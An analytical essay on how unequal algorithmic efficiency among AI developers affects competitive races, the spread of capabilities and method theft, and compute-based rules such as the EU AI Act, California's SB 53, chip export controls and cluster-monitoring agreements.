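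dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR is confident training compute did not start growing faster. If so, doubling the pace of improvement requires more than doubling the pace of efficiency gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 16-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from more compute and a factor of 4 from better methods. If each point of capability still takes the same increase in effective compute, improving twice as fast requires 256-fold growth a year. Compute still supplies a factor of 4, so methods have to supply a factor of 64. In the spillover model described earlier, a leader whose methods improved that much faster would have a far larger efficiency ratio, even if followers copied it as quickly as before.

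However, the doubling itself is uncertain. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, the data also fitted a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. AI assistance is also not the only proposed explanation. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favored an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

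nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's speed-up was large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later than it had at OpenAI. OpenAI's own speed-up in 2024 was about as large, and AI agents were then too weak to be much help to researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the link between that speed-up and reasoning models. It found a clear acceleration on three of four measures of capability, with scores for reasoning models rising roughly two to three times as fast as those for other models.

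The timing doesn't fit perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.6 AECI points over its predecessor in February 2025 with no change in pretraining loss, so Anthropic was already getting large gains from post-training well before its trend changed in late 2025. But Anthropic could still have scaled up its reinforcement learning later that year.

The two companies also sped up on different measures. OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. At Anthropic, capability sped up and loss changed much less. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while the base model hardly changes. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research. If AI assistance were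 the main cause at both companies, the patterns would probably be more similar. Much of the acceleration therefore probably came from causes specific to each company, though METR saw evidence about Anthropic that nobody else can assess.

Even if AI assistance already matters, it increases a leader's advantage only to the extent that followers lack it. Anyone who can buy access to Claude can use it for research, so the leader's head start is roughly the time between finishing a model and selling it. Anthropic's unreleased August model had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which customers could use in November. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, or about three months of progress at the rate of 29 points a year in METR's chart. A three-month head start is valuable when research is moving quickly, but it is a much smaller advantage than having AI researchers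 when rivals have none. Followers who can't buy access, or who get a deliberately weakened version, are at a greater disadvantage.

Compute for experiments may divide developers more. AI can suggest thousands of improvements, but they still have to be tested, and scale-dependent innovations need large tests. Davidson's November 2026 article considers whether such innovations make a software intelligence explosion less likely. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If an architecture shows its benefit only in large runs, as in the article's example, using AI systems as researchers doesn't reduce the compute needed to test it, unless they are better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A company with more chips can still run more of these tests.

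The dependence of efficiency gains on scale also limits the leader. If much past efficiency progress came from using old innovations in ever larger training runs, a company that automates its research but keeps its compute fixed will lose that source of gains. It could still find new architectures that bring large gains at its current scale. How much it gains this way depends on how many such architectures remain, and past innovations are a poor guide to that number.

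Whether the gap widens also depends on how fast followers improve, but no follower has published data like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and neither have Google, Meta or xAI. The closest substitute is Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight models released from January 2025 to July 2026. For a given pretraining loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall. The rest of the improvement accompanied lower loss, so followers were making progress in both pretraining and post-training.

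Ivanov's loss figures can't be compared with the leaders' because the two sets were measured on different text. OpenAI and Anthropic could download the same open models and run their own tests on them, but neither company has published such a comparison.

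## What does unequal efficiency do to a race between developers?

A private efficiency lead can make a race between AI developers safer or more dangerous. In the simplest models, a leader far ahead of its nearest rival can be careful without losing its lead, while developers who are nearly level take less care in order to stay in front. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level in late 2026, so neither could slow down much for safety without falling behind the other, however far ahead of everyone else they both were.

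### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later theory builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which would include the efficiency of its methods, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

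A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

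leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The chance of disaster falls to 20 percent if the lead doubles to 0.4 and rises to 80 percent if it halves to 0.1. Close races are dangerous in this model because the leader has to give up precautions to stay ahead.

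Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the chance of disaster. The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated with the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*, for teams whose capabilities fall randomly between 0 and 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
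| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' gains little, on average, from cutting back on safety. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

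### Hidden leads

The result about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. A "decisiveness" parameter in their model determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which a lead equal to the technological uncertainty gives the frontrunner a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead three times as large gives it 95 percent.

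When luck plays a larger part in who wins, a race is less decisive and usually safer, because developers gain less by cutting corners. Luck also changes how information about rivals' positions affects safety. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In all others, it is safer for everyone's position to be public than private.

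They give a historical example of each effect. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only 4, it had already built 40 of its own, and by 1965 it had produced more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented some of that buildup. By contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed American leaders how close the Soviets were and made them speed up a satellite program they had neglected.

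AI developers can now test each other's released models within hours, but they can't see one another's methods, training compute or unreleased models. Outsiders' error about Anthropic's training compute was so large that developers could make a mistake like the one about Soviet missiles, by either overestimating or underestimating a rival.

Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

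If each firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a firm can break an informal truce and build up a lead before its rival reacts. The lead equals the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe speed. If safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development, a firm that hides seven months of work, about as long as OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it, gains the equivalent of three and a half months at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough.

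The companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers firms that can stop for good but learn that a rival has stopped only after a random delay. Longer delays push the technology further before anyone stops, and very long delays can sustain a race that never ends. If each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, and trust is low enough, the firms always race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly shorter delays can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

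The apparent conflict between these conclusions and *Racing to the Precipice* arises because the two kinds of model concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their level of safety only once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to judge how hard it has to push. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to what their rivals do, so a firm that learns a rival is holding back can hold back too. AI developers have many chances to respond because they release a new model every few months, so the second kind of model probably fits them better.

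### What a leader does with its lead

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a developer with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to get safety right. On this view, private efficiency gains are good for safety as long as the leader is responsible and its secrets don't leak. If a rival's efficiency triples each year, a developer that is four times as efficient could stop improving for about fifteen months before the rival caught up.

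One objection is that a developer has to race to get such a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of capability, and that fierce competition draws researchers and AI labor away from safety. The lead may provide no more time for safety work at the end than the developer lost by racing to build it. This objection is weaker if the developer already has a lead from an unexpected discovery.

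A leader may also choose not to spend its lead. In one of the examples in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly at the safety threshold. Its payoffs, as multiples of its current profit rate, come out as follows:

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races immediately | Races | 0.345 |
| Slows to the safe speed | Catches up, then slows too | 0.370 |
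| Slows to the safe speed until the rival catches up | Races throughout | 0.340 |

The leader does better by slowing down if its rival will also slow down once it has caught up, and slightly worse if the rival won't. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lasting truce fails when the risk of disaster is low, even if both firms can see everything. When the risk is high, firms have a selfish reason to slow down. Developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether to expect the leader to use its lead for safety.

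People have long argued against slowing down on the grounds that a rival would press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly for slowing down in September 2026, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea.

Followers may respond to a private lead by taking more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this depends on how hostile and how capable the follower is. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close behind will use it despite the danger. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it rises. A widening efficiency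 gap could therefore raise the risk for a while, as followers fall far enough behind to become desperate, and lower it later, once they can no longer hope to win.

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and each spends a larger share on speed when more firms are in the race. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. A disaster would hit them whether or not they took part, so, as Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

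This model implies that private methods lower the risk of disaster if they drive weaker developers out of the race. An efficiency gain shared by every firm is much like an increase in every firm's resources, which always brings powerful AI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety, but increase it when there are many.

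Current evidence fits parts of several models. In the simplest, how much care the leader takes with safety depends only on its lead over the second team. In that model, OpenAI and Anthropic are so close together that even a large efficiency advantage over Chinese developers would not give either company room to slow down for safety. Between the United States and China, the situation looks more like the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with a capable follower four to eight months behind and considerable hostility. But the best-documented response of Chinese developers so far is copying through distillation, which these models mostly leave out. A follower that can catch up by copying has less reason to take risks with safety.

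The danger of such a race depends largely on whether a small lead could decide the outcome. So far it hasn't, since the lead has changed hands repeatedly and even Meta recovered within a year. People who expect AI systems to take over AI research think a lead of a few months could soon be decisive. If they are right, the most worrying results apply.

Private methods also give a leader something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that has already published everything has no discoveries left to offer.

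### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

Efficiency gains help followers reach what leaders could already do, and they help leaders go further. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. They count both cheaper chips and better algorithms as efficiency gains. An example of the access effect is that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

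If all developers receive the same efficiency gains, more and more of them can reproduce an existing capability, but those with the most compute are usually the first to reach a new one.

When a developer keeps an efficiency gain private, it can reach new capabilities sooner without making existing ones cheaper for others to develop. As a hypothetical example, suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as its rival, neither buys more, and a new capability requires nine times the leader's current effective compute.

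| | Leader gets there after | Rival gets there after | Leader is alone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve threefold a year | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| The leader also starts with a private 4× advantage | 0.7 years | 4.1 years | 3.4 years |
| As above, but secrecy slows the rival to twofold a year | 0.7 years | 6.5 years | 5.8 years |

The periods would be much shorter at the faster rates of catch-up that MIRI measured, but the pattern would be the same. The leader has the capability to itself for longer when a private advantage lets it get there sooner or when slower spillovers delay everyone else.

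This distinction matters for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design weapons. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to discover most of these capabilities first. Those developers can use the time before others catch up to build defenses, for example by using their stronger models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A longer lead gives them more time for this, but it also leaves one company with a dangerous capability that nobody else can examine. In fields that favor attackers, which may include biology, even a long lead might not be enough to develop a defense.

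The leader's advantage also depends on whether further improvement is still useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and better methods have hardly mattered since, so followers caught up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better system may earn most of the reward, so even a tiny lead can stay valuable indefinitely.

### Whether smaller developers end up close behind

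Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually bring models trained on small budgets close to the best ones. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 every year.

Their argument starts from a scaling law, in which loss falls ever more slowly as effective compute C grows:

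loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Each year, chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers get these gains, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year even though its budget never changes. The leader's grows about 14-fold. The leader pulls away at first, but its loss soon gets close to the minimum of 1.7, where extra compute makes little difference, while the small developer is still improving.

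The table shows this calculation, using their numbers. The last column adds a case they don't consider, in which the leader keeps all algorithmic progress to itself and the small developer benefits only from better chips.

| Year | Leader's spending on training | Gap in loss, shared methods | Gap in loss, private methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.49 |
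| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.30 |

With shared methods, the gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends its rival by an ever larger factor. With private methods, the gap still closes eventually, but the part of the small developer's loss that training can remove halves every 13 years instead of every 3.3. The argument therefore still holds in theory when methods are private, but it matters much less in practice. By year 20 the leader would be spending about as much as the whole world economy produces, so its budget would have to stop growing long before then, which would help the small developer.

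The timing of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With the flatter scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years instead of three. They call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators need to watch only a few developers and a responsible leader can study powerful systems before they become common. They add that a small group could use this period to accumulate power.

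More basically, the argument requires the value of AI to level off as loss does. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, some of the same researchers work out when the argument fails. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes in the long run. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few useful measures grow that slowly.

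They give the example of two software engineers. One uses AI for tasks of a fixed length and cares how often it gets them right. The success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap models will eventually be good enough for this engineer. The other wants AI to complete longer and longer tasks, and will always prefer the model with more compute behind it. The first engineer would therefore see the models converge, while the second would see the leader stay ahead. On a scale that rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the leader in the $1,000 example would extend its lead by 5.5 points every year.

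Training methods have also moved away from the original argument's assumption that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn from reinforcement learning or AI-generated data, and both have become much more important since they wrote. The argument is still convincing for abilities that have a natural limit, but it gives little reason to expect followers to catch up in research, hacking or anything else where success depends on being better than a rival.

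*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives a different condition, which guarantees that a trailing developer catches up. Roughly, every kind of further investment must improve the developer's models by at least a minimum amount. A follower might catch up without meeting this condition, but the condition shows that followers need productive ways to invest as well as leaders that slow down.

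### Prices, margins and stolen methods

The only developer with a capability can charge a high price for it until a competitor offers something similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $2 billion to develop and brings in $300 million a month above running costs until an open model matches it, after which competition removes the profit. If the match comes after 8.5 months, as it did for the first reasoning model, the developer makes about $550 million. If it comes after 4.8 months, as it did for one of the first strong agents, the developer loses about $560 million. In this example, delaying copying by a few months makes the difference between a profit and a loss, so a leader has a strong reason to hide its methods even if it expects competitors to work them out.

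Cheap open models appear to be taking a real share of use. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. The two figures are months apart, and tokens are a poor guide to revenue because customers use more of them when they are cheap. But if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, the leaders' margins will come under pressure.

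The leaders' sales had not suffered by then. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, the period in which open models caught up fastest. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a new model every 51 days on average, so by the time an open model matched one release, customers could buy a better one. This supports the view that much of the demand, like the second software engineer's, is for the best available model. However, revenue is a poor measure of margins, because a company's spending can grow even faster than its revenue.

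Customers also pay for things other than capability. Cloutier and his co-authors preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their set of tests. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe other ways a leader can turn a temporary technical lead into a lasting commercial one, such as building its model into software that customers already use.

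Buyers may gain more from competition than small developers do. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* considers a customer who pays a fixed amount per token to run a model someone else trained. If the cost of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, which the researchers consider a cautious estimate, this customer gets close to the best models much sooner than a developer with a fixed training budget. Weak developers could therefore drop out of the race while their former customers get nearly the same capabilities as everyone else.

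Keeping methods private gives other developers a reason to steal them, which they wouldn't have if the methods were published. If the leader spends $500 million to train a model, a developer that is four times less efficient would need to spend $2 billion to match it. Stealing the leader's methods could save that developer up to $1.5 billion on a single model. A developer that can buy more chips has another way to catch up, but a Chinese company that can't import them may value the methods even more.

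Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that competitors, governments or terrorist groups might try to steal the parameters of a powerful model. A thief could use the stolen model immediately, but would gain only that model. Stolen training methods can be applied to every later model, but using them takes chips and engineers, and they go out of date as the leader finds better ones.

A steady source of information is therefore worth more than a single theft, and developers can get one legally by hiring rivals' employees. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in 2023 that efficiency gains already spread mainly through employees who changed companies. A researcher who knows even a small part of a billion-dollar advantage is cheap at several million dollars a year, and that pay rises as companies publish less. Leading developers can respond by telling each employee less, but that slows their own research. Armstrong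 and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build the trust needed for an agreement.

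## What does unequal efficiency mean for rules based on compute?

Rules based on training compute work best when every developer gets about the same capability from the same compute. If one developer is ten times as efficient as another, a single threshold will either miss some of the efficient developer's strong models or catch many of the other's weak ones. Regulators can lower the threshold over time to account for efficiency gains that all developers share, but this doesn't correct for differences between developers. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but low compute is weak evidence that a model is safe to ignore.

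Regulators had practical reasons for choosing compute. Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, notes that before training starts, developers decide roughly how much compute a model will use, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it can be compared across companies. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model.

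### Two developers under one threshold

Suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer A uses ordinary methods, and developer B is ten times as efficient.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2×10²⁶ | 9×10²⁵ |
| Compute multiplier | 1 | 10 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 2×10²⁶ | 9×10²⁶ |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |

Only A has to comply with the rule, even though B's model has 4.5 times the effective compute of A's. On a scale where a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 10 points, B's model would score about 6.5 points higher.

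If developer B needs a tenth of the compute that developer A needs to build an equally strong model, a regulator that wants to catch every model as strong as A's at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to set B's threshold at 10²⁵. Applying that threshold to both developers would also catch A's models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which are weaker than the models the law was meant to cover. A single threshold anywhere in that range would miss some of B's strong models, catch some of A's weaker ones, or both. The range of compute in which models are misclassified is always as wide as the efficiency ratio, which here is a factor of ten.

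Efficiency gains are much easier to account for when all developers share them. If everyone's methods become three times as efficient each year, dividing the compute threshold by three each year keeps it at the same level of capability for all developers.

A developer can also look efficient because the rule leaves out some of the compute behind its model. Epoch AI notes that when a developer distills one model (the teacher) into another (the student), most policies count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Policies also usually leave out the compute used to train the separate models that grade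 answers during reinforcement learning.

Even compute that the rule counts can have very different effects depending on how a developer uses it. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on MATH Level 5. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely raised either score.

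### The EU and California thresholds

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A model can also qualify if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does.

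The word "cumulative" is broad and would naturally include reinforcement learning before release. Epoch AI reports that the count also includes the generation of synthetic data, which President Biden's now-revoked executive order left out. Caputo is less confident, and thinks the wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. The compute a model uses while answering is the clearest omission, because it isn't training.

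California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk, and the statute's definition also names reinforcement learning. According to National Law Review, anyone who has trained or started training a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing a new one. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

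Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. Those models are therefore not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, so the law doesn't require a transparency report for them, even though some advanced the frontier. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because Mythos and Fable may well have exceeded the threshold. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Starting a run that size would be enough to bring Anthropic under the law.

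By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would be far over the California threshold by Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, the highest figure in a chart from Our World in Data. But Epoch AI made this estimate from outside OpenAI, and about half of the notable models in its database have no compute figure at all.

A statement that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP matters less in Europe, because the undisclosed figure can easily be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, as the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was in early 2025. The EU threshold is more likely to miss efficient Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that only GPT-5 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's presumption applies only to GPT-5. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5, but Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests,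 because officials with few resources can use it to decide where to stop looking.

#### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* generally approves of SB 53 but warns that a fixed threshold will miss equally powerful models trained with less compute. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which is slower than most estimates for language models. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reach the capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier.

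| Efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2× every 16 months | 3.5×10²⁵ |
| 3× a year | 1.1×10²⁵ |
| 10× a year | 1.0×10²⁴ |

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that growing compute budgets will push more developers over the compute threshold. Both can happen at once, because training runs keep getting larger while an efficient developer can stay below the threshold with a model that would have been at the frontier when the law passed.

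The EU can adjust more easily, since the Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date. In California, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change who it covers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), legislators removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and replaced the attorney general's power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The first report is due by January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

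Under the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology has to consider in that report whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Training compute currently does badly on this criterion, because a fourfold error in estimating it, like the one Nesov may have made about the Opus 4 models, could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The department also has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and compute does much better than most alternatives on this criterion.

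### Whether efficiency undermines chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to China in 2022, assuming that a country with less compute would build weaker models. Those who argue that efficiency offsets the controls point to Chinese models that came close to American ones with roughly a tenth of the estimated training compute. Chinese developers can also read published methods and distill American models, which chip restrictions don't prevent. On this view, the controls mostly encouraged Chinese developers to become efficient.

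The opposite argument is that American developers can copy efficient methods too, so they keep their advantage in chips, and that advantage matters more if the methods are scale-dependent. Developers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. Reinforcement learning may make compute more important still, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace couldn't have lasted long, but it shows how quickly a training step that uses little compute can come to need a lot.

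Both cases are partly right. Controls can't stop a developer from eventually reaching a capability that already exists, but they can delay it, and efficiency determines how long the delay lasts. The table gives the delay in months, assuming the restricted developer has a tenth of the other side's compute for each training run and neither side's compute grows.

| | Both improve 3× a year | Both improve 10× a year |
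|---|---|---|
| Equally efficient | 25 | 12 |
| Restricted developer is 4× as efficient | 10 | 5 |
| Unrestricted developer is 4× as efficient | 40 | 19 |

The same tenfold gap in chips can produce a lead of anywhere from five months to more than three years. The observed gap between leading American and Chinese models is four to eight months, near the bottom of that range. The controls also account for only part of the chip gap, because American companies have more money and would probably have more chips even without the controls.

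If American developers have much better private methods, protecting those methods is part of the same policy as restricting chips. The delay depends on the logarithm of the advantage, so leaking a fourfold advantage in methods would shorten it by 60 percent as much as giving away a tenfold advantage in chips. A government that restricts chips but ignores security at its country's AI laboratories would leave much of its lead unprotected.

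### Agreements that monitor large computing clusters

Several proposals for an international agreement to slow AI development depend on finding and monitoring large groups of chips, because chips are harder to hide than research. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figure is bad news for most of these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would have made algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If a leading model needs no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner.

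An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.3×10²² a year. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 8,000 chips for a year. Suppose an agreement ignores clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips. A hidden project just under that limit could perform about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP in a year, an eighth of what the training run requires. If the project's training efficiency improves threefold a year, it could get the same result from a year of training on its cluster after about 23 months, or after about 11 months if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

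Differences between developers make the calculation much less certain. Suppose the negotiators based the 1,000-chip limit on ordinary methods, but the hidden project had stolen methods that were four times better. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the project would need to wait less than eight months instead of 23. To choose a safe limit, the negotiators would have to know how efficient the world's best developer is, and that developer has strong reasons to keep this secret.

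A second commenter, 2001zhaozhao, makes a narrower claim than backslashN, arguing that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause can't last as long. Nesov thinks this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a model at its level still takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and a stronger one takes more. So monitoring could still keep the most capable models out of reach of small clusters for a while.

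A hidden project would normally also need far more compute for experiments than for the final training run. But Plan A would remove much of that need by sharing every advance. Publishing methods is safe only while the monitoring threshold stays well below the compute they require. Inspectors could lower the threshold as methods improve, but each reduction would give them many more sites to inspect, including ordinary businesses and universities.

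### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on results avoids some of these problems. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. In the earlier example, developers A and B would have to stop at the same loss, even though B needed only a tenth of the compute to reach it.

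Kaplan has three objections. The most basic is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives the examples from Kaplan's article, as the Japanese news site oaoage lists them, with scores on Anthropic's capability index (AECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
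| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. So a loss limit restricts developers equally only if they are equally good at post-training. A developer that gets more out of reinforcement learning can build a much stronger model under the same limit.

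Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues, who analysed the proposal for the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing has an infinite loss, since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler changes, such as an unusual tokenizer, might have legitimate purposes. Larsen and colleagues admit that it could be unclear what counts as cheating.

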